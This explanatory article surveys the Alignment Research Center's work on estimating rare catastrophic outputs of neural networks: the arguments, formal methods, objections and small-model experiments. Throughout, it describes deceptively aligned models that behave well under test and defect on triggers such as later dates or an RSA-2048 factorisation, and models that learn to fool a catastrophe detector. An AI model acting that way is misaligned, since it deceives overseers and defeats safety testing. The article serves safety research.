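# Estimating the probability of rare catastrophic AI outputs: the Alignment Research Center's approach

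## The problem and ARC's argument for estimating without finding bad inputs

Low probability estimation is the task of estimating how often a machine learning model's output has a given property when such outputs are too rare to appear in a practical number of samples. Interest in the problem comes mainly from AI safety. A developer can't be sure that a model will never do something disastrous just because it behaved well in many trials, since a disaster that happens once in a trillion uses will almost certainly not happen in a billion tests.

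The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small non-profit that does theoretical research on how to explain neural networks' behaviour formally, from their internal workings. It is separate from METR, which evaluates AI models and began as an ARC project called ARC Evals, according to METR's profile of ARC's current head, *Paul Christiano*. In September 2024, Mark Xu set out ARC's case for low probability estimation in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. Its central claim is that one can estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically without finding any input on which it does so.

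### The quantity to estimate

Xu imagines a powerful AI system M that helps with engineering projects by suggesting an action M(x) for each project description x. Nearly all of its suggestions are useful, but some description might lead it to suggest an action that causes large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. Xu uses "catastrophic" only for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian would not count.

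The formal problem needs two more ingredients: a catastrophe detector C, which is a program that labels each output as catastrophic (1) or not (0), and an input distribution D, which is a formally specified rule for drawing inputs at random. The target is then

p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

Wu and Hilton (2024) use the same definition in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Specifying M, C and D makes p a definite number, whether or not anyone can compute it. This is much of the problem's appeal for theorists, since all the difficulty of deciding what counts as harm is confined to defining C.

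Xu assumes that C has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, that a useful M exists which never sets it off, and that C takes little enough computing time to use in training but too much to run on every output afterwards. (If C could run on every output, developers could simply filter them.) As an example of C, Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, suggests a weaker and more trustworthy model with an extremely large amount of computing time to think through the consequences of each proposed action. These assumptions isolate the question of estimation, though it may not be possible to build such a detector or choose a suitable D.

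### Why sampling and adversarial training fall short

The obvious way to estimate p is naive sampling, which means drawing n inputs from D, running the model on each, and counting how often the event occurs. This works when p is much larger than 1/n, but when p is much smaller, the count is nearly always zero. Suppose the budget is a billion runs, an example figure from Hilton (2025), *Low probability estimation*. The chance of seeing no catastrophes is about 90% if p is 10⁻¹⁰ and almost 100% if p is 10⁻²⁰. A count of zero therefore does little to distinguish the two cases, and shows only, with 95% confidence, that p is below about 3 × 10⁻⁹. The difference between them matters once the model is widely used. Over a trillion runs on similar inputs, a p of 10⁻¹⁰ means about a hundred catastrophes, while a p of 10⁻²⁰ means a one in a hundred million chance of a single one.

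Inputs may also change after testing. Wu and Hilton point to "jailbreaks", inputs that people design to make a model misbehave, and to models that pursue the wrong goal in conditions unlike their training. An event that almost never happens on the test distribution can become common on the inputs the model receives later. So p matters mostly because a tiny but unexpected probability is a warning about worst-case behaviour.

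The usual remedy for rare misbehaviour is adversarial training, which means searching for inputs on which a model misbehaves and training it on them. According to Xu, this can fail if users stumble on inputs that the searchers (the "red team") never considered, or if attackers search with more resources than the red team had. In either case, the method can't be applied until someone finds a specific bad input.

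Such an input is especially hard to produce under deceptive alignment, where a model with harmful aims behaves well while it believes it is in training or being tested. In the strategy Wu describes, the model checks each input for clues, such as the dates on newspaper headlines. If the input could plausibly have come from training, the model does exactly what a benign model would do. Otherwise, it pursues its own aims. Wu adds that training on staged temptations might only make the model better at telling staged inputs from real ones. Christiano (2026) writes in *Returning to ARC* that AI systems already recognise when someone is evaluating them.

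### The argument from a deceptive model's mistakes

A model that follows this strategy has to judge whether each input is a test. Xu argues that however good the model is at this, it will probably have some small chance of mistaking a test for the real thing and acting. Its probability of catastrophe on the test distribution should therefore be higher than a benign model's, even if both are tiny. Catastrophic actions are also complicated, so a benign model is very unlikely to produce a working doomsday device by accident. Its p should be far below that of a model that sometimes tries to produce one.

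To see why this helps, suppose the deceptive model misjudges one test in 10¹², while the benign model would accidentally cause a catastrophe once in 10³⁰. A billion samples would probably contain no catastrophe from either model. But the rates differ by 18 orders of magnitude, so estimates that were off by a factor of a million in either direction would still tell the two models apart. The estimator only has to detect that there are conditions under which a model would deliberately do harm, and does not need to work out the benign model's accident rate.

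This also suggests a different way to use a red team. Xu treats the team as a process that generates inputs, a distribution D, rather than as people who supply particular inputs. Then p is the team's chance of success per attempt, and one can try to estimate it even if the team has never succeeded. Wu and Hilton say D would need to be "wide enough" to give some probability, however small, to any input the model might meet in deployment. So broad a distribution risks false alarms, and they add that the definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that no model could meet it by accident. The argument is weakest where it assumes that the model's mistakes fall within D, since a model that misbehaves only after a signal to which D gives no probability makes no mistakes on D.

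Developers could also use the estimate in training. Wu and Hilton observe that if the estimate is a differentiable function of the model's parameters, developers could lower it by gradient descent, the procedure of small repeated adjustments already used to train the model. When the estimator works by finding bad inputs, this is essentially adversarial training, but an estimator that needs no bad inputs would provide a new training method. ARC still aims to develop one. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes a plan to estimate the probability of catastrophe without "so much as a single sample" of it, and then to train the model to lower the estimate.

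### Cases where searching is hard and estimating is not

This approach depends on being able to estimate a probability even when searching for bad inputs is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give an example from cryptography. SHA-256 is a hash function that turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. It is quick to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to run backwards. Suppose that M outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input and that C returns 1 when the hash is all zeros. Finding such an input by trial and error would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or about 10⁷⁷. But we can easily estimate the probability that C returns 1 by treating the hash as 256 random bits, which gives 2⁻²⁵⁶.

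The reasoning behind that answer appeared earlier in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022). SHA-256 performs a long series of simple operations on bits. If one assumes that the inputs to each operation are independent, essentially every intermediate value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so is each output bit. If the output bits are also independent of one another, the chance that all 256 are zero is 2⁻²⁵⁶. The same assumptions give a chance of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, that at least one 256-bit input hashes to all zeros. So there is about a 37% chance that no such input exists, in which case the true p for inputs of that length is exactly zero. The figure of 2⁻²⁵⁶ is an unmeasured best guess by someone who has noticed no structure in the function.

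A hash function has no aims, but Hilton also offers an example closer to the worry, a model that checks on every input whether 2032 has arrived, without its developers' knowledge. It behaves as they wish unless it concludes that 2032 has arrived, in which case it does something completely different. To expose it by search, a tester would have to write a document that leads the model to that conclusion. Changing the dates on old newspaper articles may not be enough, because an intelligent model could detect that the rest of the news does not fit. For example, an article might name a president whom the model rates as an unlikely winner.

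Hilton suggests randomising such details instead of guessing them. The tester fills in the president's name and other facts at random, and hopes that the resulting distribution includes an article that would convince the model. If ten details each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of matching the model's expectations, a convincing article would turn up about once in 10³⁰ draws, too rarely for sampling to find one. An estimator that uses the model's internals might not need to find one. Suppose that one neuron fires when the president's name matches, two others fire when other details match, and the harmful behaviour follows when all three fire together. Someone who notices this can estimate how often it would happen from the three separate firing rates, without having an article that triggers all three.

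Hilton adds that one might define D implicitly, for instance as the distribution of inputs that hash to a long string of zeros. Nobody can sample from that distribution, but an estimator might still be able to use its description.

### Multiplying probabilities, and when that goes wrong

In a more complex example from Xu, the detector represents each proposed action as a point in an abstract space and flags the action if it lies too far out in 20 specific directions at once. For each direction, an analyst finds a feature of M that pushes the action out in that direction. A feature is a pattern in M's activations, the numbers a neural network computes at its intermediate layers. Each feature is active on 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active together is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰.

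Each factor in this product is easy to measure. Ten thousand samples are enough to estimate a rate of 1 in 100 to within about 10%, and even if all 20 measurements were 10% too high, the product would be too large by less than a factor of 7. The estimate can fail in the multiplication, which is the only step that extrapolates from common events to an extremely rare one. If one cause drives all 20 features, so that they are active on the same 1% of inputs, the true probability is 10⁻², which is 10³⁸ times the estimate.

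Much weaker dependence can make the estimate nearly as wrong. Suppose the 20 features are independent except on one input in a million, where a common cause switches them all on. Each feature's rate barely changes from 1 in 100, so measuring the rates wouldn't reveal the common cause, yet p is now at least 10⁻⁶. A deceptive model's decision to act could be such a cause. An estimator that multiplied the rates without looking for common causes would miss the case ARC most wants to catch.

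These examples use the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as independent until some identified structure links them. Christiano and colleagues apply it to averages as well as probabilities, so the default estimate for E[XY], the average of a product, is E[X]E[Y]. Mathematicians constantly reason this way, and Christiano and colleagues credit Terence Tao with an explicit statement of the principle.

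Christiano and colleagues' leading example concerns prime numbers. A random number up to N is prime with probability of roughly 1/ln N, so by default x and x + 2 are both prime with probability 1/(ln N)². The same reasoning gives the same answer for x and x + 1, but that answer is badly wrong because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. For x and x + 2, all the known corrections together raise the estimate by only about 30%. One of them is that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. Until someone finds a proof, a further correction could still change the estimate completely. Christiano and colleagues accept that weakness because they want an estimate even where proof is out of reach, and they already named estimating rare failures in AI systems as an application.

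### Following a distribution through the network

Xu describes a layer-by-layer procedure for applying the idea to a whole network, which Xu considers flawed but easy to explain. If C is also a neural network, then M followed by C forms one larger network whose final output is 1 or 0. The procedure starts with D at the input. It works out the distribution of activations that the first layer would produce, replaces it with a close match from some simpler family of distributions, feeds the replacement into the next layer, and repeats. The estimate of p is the probability that the last distribution gives to the output 1.

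Without the replacements, the answer would be exact, but the distributions would soon become too complicated to handle. Wu calls the exact steps "deduction" and the simplifying steps "projection". If the chosen family contains only finite lists of inputs, the procedure amounts to running the model on every item, and the estimate is zero unless the list contains a bad input. A broader family can give a positive estimate even when no bad input has been found.

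Xu's first proposal uses Gaussian distributions, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. Specifying one takes only a mean vector μ, which holds the average of each activation, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the activations vary individually and together. The algorithm is the same as the "covariance propagation" of Christiano and colleagues. Wu works out the formulas for networks that alternate linear layers with ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

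A linear layer, which turns x into Ax + b, needs no approximation. The new mean is Aμ + b and the new covariance is AΣAᵀ. A ReLU takes more work. For a single activation with mean μ and standard deviation σ, let α = μ/σ, and let φ and Φ be the density and the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. After the ReLU,

mean = μΦ(α) + σφ(α)

mean square = (μ² + σ²)Φ(α) + μσφ(α)

and the variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean. The covariance between two activations has no closed formula after a ReLU, but numerical integration in two dimensions gives it. The resulting distribution is no longer Gaussian. The procedure carries on with the Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, which is the closest one by a standard measure of mismatch, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

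Tracking covariances corrects some of the errors that come from treating everything as independent. If z is a standard Gaussian variable, the default rule estimates the average of z × z as 0 × 0 = 0. Adding the covariance of z with itself gives the right answer, 1. The method can also detect events that sampling would never reveal. Wu's example is a network that computes ReLU(x − 10) for a standard Gaussian input x. Any feasible number of samples returns only zeros, so sampling can't distinguish this network from one that always outputs zero. But the input to the ReLU is Gaussian with mean −10 and standard deviation 1, so it exceeds zero with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴.

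However, the projection step can seriously distort a tail. For example, applying a ReLU to a Gaussian activation with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives outputs with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. Half of these outputs are exactly zero and none are negative, but a Gaussian with the same mean and variance places about a quarter of its probability below zero. The true chance that the output exceeds 4 is about 3 × 10⁻⁵. Under the Gaussian, it is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is too low by a factor of roughly 90,000.

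For training, Xu proposes choosing the starting mean and covariance that make the estimated probability of catastrophe as large as possible, and then adjusting M to make that estimate small. This is adversarial training against a distribution of inputs instead of one input at a time. Xu reported in 2024 that, in ARC's experiments so far, such methods had not outperformed importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event common and then reweights the results to estimate the event's probability under the original distribution.

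Xu's other proposal describes the activations at each layer as a weighted sum of fixed feature vectors, with each weight drawn independently from its own distribution. The presumption of independence then applies to features, where it is more likely to be roughly true than for raw activations. The idea resembles the sparse autoencoder, which interpretability researchers use to break activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. But a sparse autoencoder learns from samples, and if none of them is a catastrophic input, it may never learn the features that matter. Xu's variant derives each layer's features from the modelled distribution at the previous layer, by minimising a bound on the KL divergence that can be calculated without running the model on any inputs.

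In principle, such a calculation can reflect events far too rare to sample. But KL divergence is an average dominated by ordinary behaviour. A "lethality" feature might say a lot about the risk of catastrophe and almost nothing about the model's usual activations, so leaving it out would barely increase the divergence. Xu left finding a better measure as one of the approach's major open questions. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* includes a broader version of this question among ARC's unsolved subproblems. Explaining everything a model does will probably be too hard, so ARC needs a way to focus on explaining potentially catastrophic behaviour.

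## Theoretical objections and counterexamples

Some of the sharpest counterexamples to ARC's approach come from ARC itself. The appendices to Xu's post for ARC describe several ways the estimates could be wrong or useless, and readers of the post added more. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, later wrote a series of posts on the obstacles he saw. ARC links to his posts from its page *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* for readers who want to understand the objections.

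### Accurate estimates are computationally hard

The most general objection comes from complexity theory. Accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary efficient program is at least NP-hard, so a fast way to do it would also give fast solutions to a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

Xu illustrates this with 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true-or-false values to a formula's variables satisfies all of its clauses. Each clause lists at most three conditions, at least one of which must be true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, so the probability p that a random assignment satisfies the formula is 2⁻ⁿ if there is exactly one solution and 0 if there are none. A method that always estimated p to within a factor of a million would return zero only for formulas with no solution, so it would solve 3-SAT. Sampling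 stops helping at around 30 variables, where a single solution is one assignment in a billion.

Best guesses are much easier to come by. Xu's example has five variables and three clauses:

(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅)

Each clause fails for one of the eight settings of its three variables, so it holds with probability 7/8. Treating the clauses as independent gives (7/8)³, or about 0.67. In fact, each clause fails on 4 of the 32 assignments, and no two clauses can fail together. For example, the first fails only when x₃ is true and the second only when x₃ is false. That leaves 32 − 12 = 20 solutions, so p is 20/32 = 0.625. The estimate is about 7% too high because independence would make some of the failures overlap.

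Xu also describes refinements. One fixes how many variables are true before treating the clauses as independent, which helps when negated variables are much rarer or much more common than plain ones. If a fraction q of the variables are true, the first clause holds with probability of about 1 − q(1 − q)². (Xu's post gives q²(1 − q), which is the chance that all three of the clause's conditions hold.) The refinement changes almost nothing in this example, since the formula contains five plain variables and four negated ones. Correcting for a single variable can matter more. If one variable appears in 20 clauses and is never negated, the correction raises the estimate about sevenfold. Xu suggests combining many such corrections by linear regression, which lowers the average squared error but can produce "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

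None of these refinements avoids the hardness result. Xu replies that an estimate only needs to be based on as much information as the model's training process used. Suppose M acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies some formula F with k clauses. If someone drew F at random, (7/8)ᵏ is the average p over all the formulas they could have drawn, so it is a sensible estimate even if nobody can tell whether this particular F has a solution. If training selected F because it was easy to satisfy, the same estimate would be terrible. But the training process would then have had the information needed to correct it, and would have used only limited computing. ARC hopes to build its estimate alongside the model, starting from the assumption that M is random and revising the estimate as training changes M.

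This makes the target more realistic, since harmful aims that arise in training needn't be as obscure as the worst possible formula. But the finished model may not reveal the information the estimator needs. For instance, someone could choose an assignment first and then write clauses that it satisfies. If they do this carefully, the formula can look much like a random one, and only someone who saw it being built would know that it has a solution.

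*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* discusses a more general version of this problem. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that an efficient observer learns nothing from the code beyond its input–output behaviour. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them "would be hopeless in the worst case". ARC proposes to watch training and record each structure as it forms. A developer could do this for its own new models, but not for a finished model whose training nobody recorded. ARC also does not fully understand any non-trivial example of this kind of structure.

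Matolcsi objects that the standard is unclear. After more than a year at ARC, he still couldn't explain what it would mean to know as much about a specific rare output as the training process does. Even with a clear standard, the plan depends on explanations being not much harder to find than the behaviour they explain, and in *Returning to ARC* Christiano puts the odds of that at "less than 50-50".

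### Forgetting how a value was computed

The layer-by-layer procedure can fail when a later layer repeats an earlier computation. Let h be a complicated function that returns 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, with no pattern that an estimator could find. The first layer of a network takes x and passes on both x and y = h(x). The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the result equals y. This network always outputs 1, but the procedure estimates the probability of that output as 0.5. After the first layer, the procedure keeps only a distribution over x and y, and h is too complicated for that distribution to capture how y depends on x. It therefore treats y and the second h(x) as independent coin flips, which match half the time.

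A single error of a factor of two wouldn't matter much, but these errors multiply. If a harmful action required 40 such comparisons to succeed, each with a different function, the estimate would be 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹², even though the action would happen every time. A commenter on Xu's post described a more realistic case, in which a model plans to turn on its developers when someone factors RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The model runs N separate checks to make sure nobody is fooling it. A genuine factorisation passes them all, so an estimator that misses this common cause will underestimate the risk by a factor that grows exponentially with N. The commenter expected this pattern to be fairly common, because networks often combine many pieces of evidence to infer a single cause.

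Missed connections can also make an estimate too high. The same commenter imagined a model that would make up fake bioweapon instructions for a science-fiction story but would never give real ones. An estimator that didn't capture how the model distinguishes real instructions from fake ones could overestimate the probability of real ones.

Xu handles the h(x) example by noticing that both layers do the same computation and modelling h(x) as one coin flip that they share. This gives the correct estimate of 1, but it requires modelling the activations of the whole network together. The commenter objected that tracking the correlations between every pair of layers would take at least as much compute as training M, and probably far more once C was included. Xu replied that the estimator would only have to track correlations that training had selected and could treat the rest as random. But Xu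 agreed that it was "not that likely that everything pans out as hoped", and was open to learning some of the structure from experiments.

A similar problem affects research on certified robustness, which tries to prove that small changes to an input can't change a network's answer. One common method, interval analysis, tracks the range of values that each activation could take. If x is between 0 and 1, simple interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two terms as if they could vary independently. *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* proves, as its main theorem, that no non-invertible function can be built so that interval analysis is precise everywhere.

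When a reader asked why ARC expected to do better, Xu answered that ARC wants best guesses, whereas certified methods must produce guaranteed bounds, which quickly become too broad to be useful. The difference is real, but Xu acknowledged that there may be no way to know whether a best guess is reasonable, especially after developers have trained a model against it.

### The trouble with consistent activations

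Modelling all the activations together creates a further difficulty, because the distribution might give some probability to combinations of activations that no input could produce. Suppose M contains checks that its own activations are consistent. In reality these checks always pass, but they would sometimes fail under the modelled distribution, so the estimate would include behaviour that can never occur.

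The alternative is to allow only combinations that some input produces. The model of the activations then corresponds to a distribution over inputs, and the estimate is the exact rate of catastrophe on those inputs. This rules out some sensible guesses. Suppose a function f has N possible inputs, with a 50% chance that it returns 0 on all of them and a 50% chance that it returns 1 on exactly one. Finding out which is computationally infeasible. The reasonable estimate of p is the average of 0 and 1/N, which is 1/(2N). But an estimate that is exact on some set of real inputs can be positive only if f returns 1 on some input. Since the estimator can't determine whether it does, it will generally have to output 0, which hides the risk and leaves training with nothing to reduce.

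From these two examples, ARC concluded that the layer-by-layer framework was "fundamentally flawed". An estimator has to analyze the whole network at once, and its answer shouldn't come from any particular distribution over activations. It might instead keep only high-level properties such as moments, which are averages of activations and of their products. No real distribution would need to have those moments, as long as the estimator had not found a specific contradiction. Such an estimator could therefore give an answer like 1/(2N). Xu cites the sum-of-squares algorithm, an existing method that works with moments in this way, as an example of how such a procedure might look.

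The conclusion is a good reason to abandon the simplest methods, but it doesn't provide a replacement. In particular, Xu gives no rule for deciding which contradictions an estimator can safely overlook. An estimator that overlooks the fact that h(x) always equals h(x) goes back to estimating 0.5.

### Misses and false alarms

Even a perfect estimator would only measure how often the detector C returns 1. Xu's default plan is to use a weaker, trusted model with extra time to think as the detector, as in Wu's example. That model could also question M about each part of a proposed action, run its own experiments, and flag anything it didn't understand.

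A smarter M might still propose catastrophic actions that C usually fails to recognise. This is tolerable if C has some chance of recognising them, and Xu told a commenter that one in a million would be fine. At that rate, the deceptive model that mistakes one test in 10¹² for a real situation would have a measured p of 10⁻¹⁸, still a trillion times the benign model's 10⁻³⁰. But if C has no chance of recognising some catastrophes, and M can identify which ones, M can plan only those and appear benign.

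False alarms could also outnumber real detections. Image classifiers make arbitrary mistakes on deliberately altered images, and C may similarly mistake some harmless actions for catastrophes. If a benign model produced one of these actions on one input in 10¹⁵, its false alarms would be a thousand times as common as the deceptive model's detected slips. Making C more cautious would reduce misses but increase false alarms. Training adds to the problem because M can lower the estimate either by becoming safer or by learning to fool C.

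ARC hopes to strengthen the detector with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would determine whether an action looks benign because it is benign or because M chose it to look that way. As of 2026, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody had formulated this idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and its author doubted that anyone at ARC could explain in detail how it would work. Xu had given the detector low priority in 2024 because ARC seemed more likely to fail at estimating p than at finding a useful definition of catastrophe. That order of work may be sensible, but it leaves the objection unanswered.

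### Signals that only the model can foresee

Xu suggests adding noise to training inputs to help D cover the inputs on which a deceptive model would misbehave. In the limit, this gives uniformly random inputs, which include every possible trigger, though the triggers may be highly unrealistic. AI systems could also rewrite training inputs into more realistic traps. At a talk in 2025, someone asked Hilton why the probability on an ordinary distribution should be evidence about the probability on a more adversarial one. He replied that adversarial training also depends on someone coming up with plausible situations, but he wasn't sure this was a very good answer.

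Matolcsi uses RSA-2048, an old example of Christiano's, to show how badly this can fail. A model behaves well until its prompt contains the number's prime factors, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find. If D fills in a random 1,024-bit number, the chance of picking one of the two factors is around 10⁻³⁰⁸. Even a perfect estimate would be that small, and the signal for training the bad behavior away would be too weak to distinguish from noise. A tester who suspected this trigger could define D implicitly, as the set of prompts that contain the correct factors. But the trigger could instead be a different puzzle, or a prediction about the future that the model's developers would never think of.

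ARC answers that the estimator should understand the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does. If the model expects a signal, the estimate should include that expectation. Matolcsi points out that this amounts to eliciting latent knowledge, ARC's older, unsolved problem of extracting what a model knows. He also doubts that following distributions through a network would help, since the relevant probability is in the one computation that produces the model's plan. Matolcsi seems right on this point, because ARC's answer describes what information an estimator would need but not how to obtain it.

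A similar problem arises with ordinary data. Suppose, Matolcsi says, that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and that each property appears in 2 of 10,000 samples. Multiplying the three rates gives 8 × 10⁻¹², which is 25 million times too low if the properties always occur together. The correlation comes from the people who write prompts, so studying the network may not reveal it. ARC's position was that the estimator has to account for the correlation only if the model has learned it. Matolcsi finds that reasonable, but concludes that the estimates would then be of little use for predicting everyday misbehaviour.

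In a reply on a related post of his, an ARC researcher conceded that no realistic application could avoid this issue. More recently, ARC has accepted sampling as a way to learn about the data, but it still does not trust samples of the model's behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* argues that training may have shaped the model to fool its developers, whereas nothing has shaped the world to do so. Sampling prompts is a sensible way to discover that untrue prompts are often unkind, but it helps less when the combination that matters is too rare to appear in the data. ARC says it has spent very little time on the problem.

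### Long interactions and outside tools

An AI agent can do harm over thousands of steps, while reading its own earlier output and using other software. A member of Hilton's audience suggested that real threats would be much more complex and interactive than one bad input. Hilton agreed that the method would have to cover long sequences of randomly sampled output, and perhaps calls to a Python interpreter, and said this "sounds kind of scarily ambitious". This is one reason ARC studies examples from number theory and cryptography as well as neural networks, since it wants a method that can handle any formal system.

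C would have the same problem if it had to reason at length. A 100-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens goes through a million layers of computation, and at each token it makes an abrupt choice between possible words. One commenter doubted that Xu's methods could show that a long chain of reasoning would always end in the right verdict. Xu thought that going from one pass to many was probably not that bad, since estimating a single pass would already require handling abstract concepts. The hope, so far only an intuition, is that a model whose own reasoning stays reliable over many steps has some stabilising structure that an estimator could use to keep its errors from growing.

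Matolcsi's test is to give ChatGPT ten random words from an English dictionary and estimate the probability that it writes at least 100 words ending with "I want to kill you". He considers a reliable estimate clearly impossible because there are so many unlikely ways to reach that ending. If ChatGPT can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds there. The example is somewhat unfair to ARC, which doesn't need to know how often a benign model would produce an alarming sentence by accident. But the estimator would still have to pick out any deliberate way of causing harm from all the accidental ones.

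A simpler option is trusted monitoring, in which a weaker model that developers trust checks the stronger model's outputs during use. The commenter argued that if C took little enough compute to run in a single pass, monitoring would solve most of the problems that Xu wanted estimation to solve. Monitoring doesn't require choosing D, and it can examine whole interactions as they happen. Xu replied that monitoring may catch a dangerous action when there is no safe alternative to fall back on, and that it doesn't produce a model that is unlikely to attempt dangerous actions. The commenter accepted the first point. If estimation worked, it could also use a detector that caught only one catastrophe in a million, which would be almost useless as a monitor. But the commenter's case for monitoring is strong when the detector is reasonably reliable and takes little compute.

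### Using the estimate only as a training signal

Matolcsi is more hopeful about a modest version of the plan, in which developers use the estimate to train against whole distributions of inputs, as Xu proposed, but don't treat the estimate as a real probability. He thinks this could improve on ordinary adversarial training even without a guarantee, and that experiments with far simpler tools than ARC's could be fairly useful.

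He still sees serious difficulties. The red team would have to describe a complex distribution of realistic inputs and predict, without pointing to an example, that the model might misbehave on some of them. The estimate would also have to stay reliable during training, or the model could learn to lower the number without becoming safer. An ARC researcher who replied to him in 2025 said that one of the biggest objections was that small estimates would be lost in the noise. The researcher added that Christiano still thought ARC could resolve this problem, but that in the short term ARC would focus on the narrower goal of getting its estimation methods to work on neural networks at all.

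## Experiments on trained language models

In ARC's first empirical paper, Wu and Hilton tested estimation methods on language models small enough for them to measure the true probabilities by brute force. The models were transformers (the type of network behind today's chatbots) with one, two or four layers, trained on web text and computer code. Each reads a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs the token with the highest logit. Instead of the probability of a catastrophe, Wu and Hilton estimated the probability that the model would output one particular token t.

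The inputs came from eight distributions, including random English words, strings of hexadecimal characters, and fragments of Python code that end in a colon. Each distribution draws its tokens independently. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran the model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and chose up to 256 target tokens that it output with a frequency between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was then limited to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, too few for naive sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

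### Estimating by search

Importance sampling replaces D with a distribution Q under which the event is more common. If D(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of an input x under the two distributions, then

p = E[(D(x)/Q(x)) · 1{M(x) = t}], with x drawn from Q,

where 1{M(x) = t} is 1 if the model outputs t and 0 otherwise. An input that Q makes a thousand times more likely counts for a thousandth as much. The average is right for any Q that covers every input leading to t, but with a poorly chosen Q it takes far too many samples to settle down.

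Wu and Hilton tried two ways of choosing Q. One, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), keeps the tokens independent but favours those that raise the logit of t. At each position, it multiplies a token's original probability by exp(s/T), where s is a gradient-based linear estimate of how much the token raises that logit and T is an adjustable temperature. The method misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens. For example, if the logit of t is high only when the last two tokens match, no token looks helpful on its own.

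Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can account for combinations of tokens because it weights each whole input by exp(M_t(x)/T), where M_t(x) is the logit of t. The resulting distribution can't be sampled directly, so MHIS takes a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time and accepting or rejecting each change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in the right proportions. It uses gradients to propose changes, as does Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an existing algorithm for finding jailbreaks. Both importance sampling methods are in effect automated red-teaming, and both return an estimate of zero if they never find an input that produces t.

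### Estimating by recombining activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) is a form of activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to a model's activations or logits and reads the rare event's probability off its tail. QLD doesn't need an input that produces t. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the final activations, the vector from which the model computes its logits.
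2. Rescale ("whiten") these vectors so that they vary equally in every direction and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
3. Find the shortest rescaled vector that would make the model output t. Split each recorded vector into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
4. Combine every a with every b, including those from different inputs, and calculate the fraction of the n² combinations that would produce t.

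With 65,536 samples, this gives about 4.3 billion synthetic samples. QLD doesn't have to test them individually, because for any b, the values of a that produce t form a single interval. Sorting the a's makes it quick to count how many fall inside it.

The benefit depends on how evenly the event depends on a and b. Suppose both are independent standard Gaussian numbers and the model outputs t when a + b exceeds 14.1, which has a probability p of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. This is most likely to happen with a and b both around 7.1, and each has a roughly √p chance of being that large. Naive sampling needs both in the same input, which takes about 1/p samples. QLD can combine a large a from one input with a large b from another, so it needs only about p^(−1/2) samples. For p = 10⁻⁹, that reduces a billion samples to about 32,000. If the event depended on a alone, recombining would gain nothing. With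 an uneven split, the gain falls in between. If b counts twice as much as a, QLD needs about p^(−5/9) samples.

All of this relies on the presumption that a and b are independent. Whitening makes them uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other in other ways.

Wu and Hilton also included a simple baseline. It measures how far the logit of t falls below the highest logit on random inputs, treats this gap as roughly Gaussian, and estimates how often the gap would shrink to zero.

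### Scores and what they mean

To compare methods across such a wide range of probabilities, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate p̂:

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too low scores 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b before scoring it. They chose a, b and c for each method and distribution to minimise the loss, leaving out the token being scored. They used the best constant guess in place of naive sampling.

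| Average loss (lower is better) | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian baseline | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance samplers beat QLD on average at every size. QLD came first in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution (Spanish words on the one-layer model). QLD's lead over a constant guess fell from 0.80 with one layer to 0.46 with four, while MHIS's rose from 0.94 to 1.15. But no method was very accurate. A method would have a loss of 1.48 if all its estimates were about 4 times too low, or about 11 times too high.

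Giving QLD many more samples improved its estimates only up to a point, and it still did worse than the importance samplers. An uneven split between a and b would matter less with more samples, so Wu and Hilton attribute the remaining error to the assumption that a and b are independent. One practical advantage of QLD is that it can reuse the same samples for all 256 target tokens, while ITGIS and MHIS need new samples for each one.

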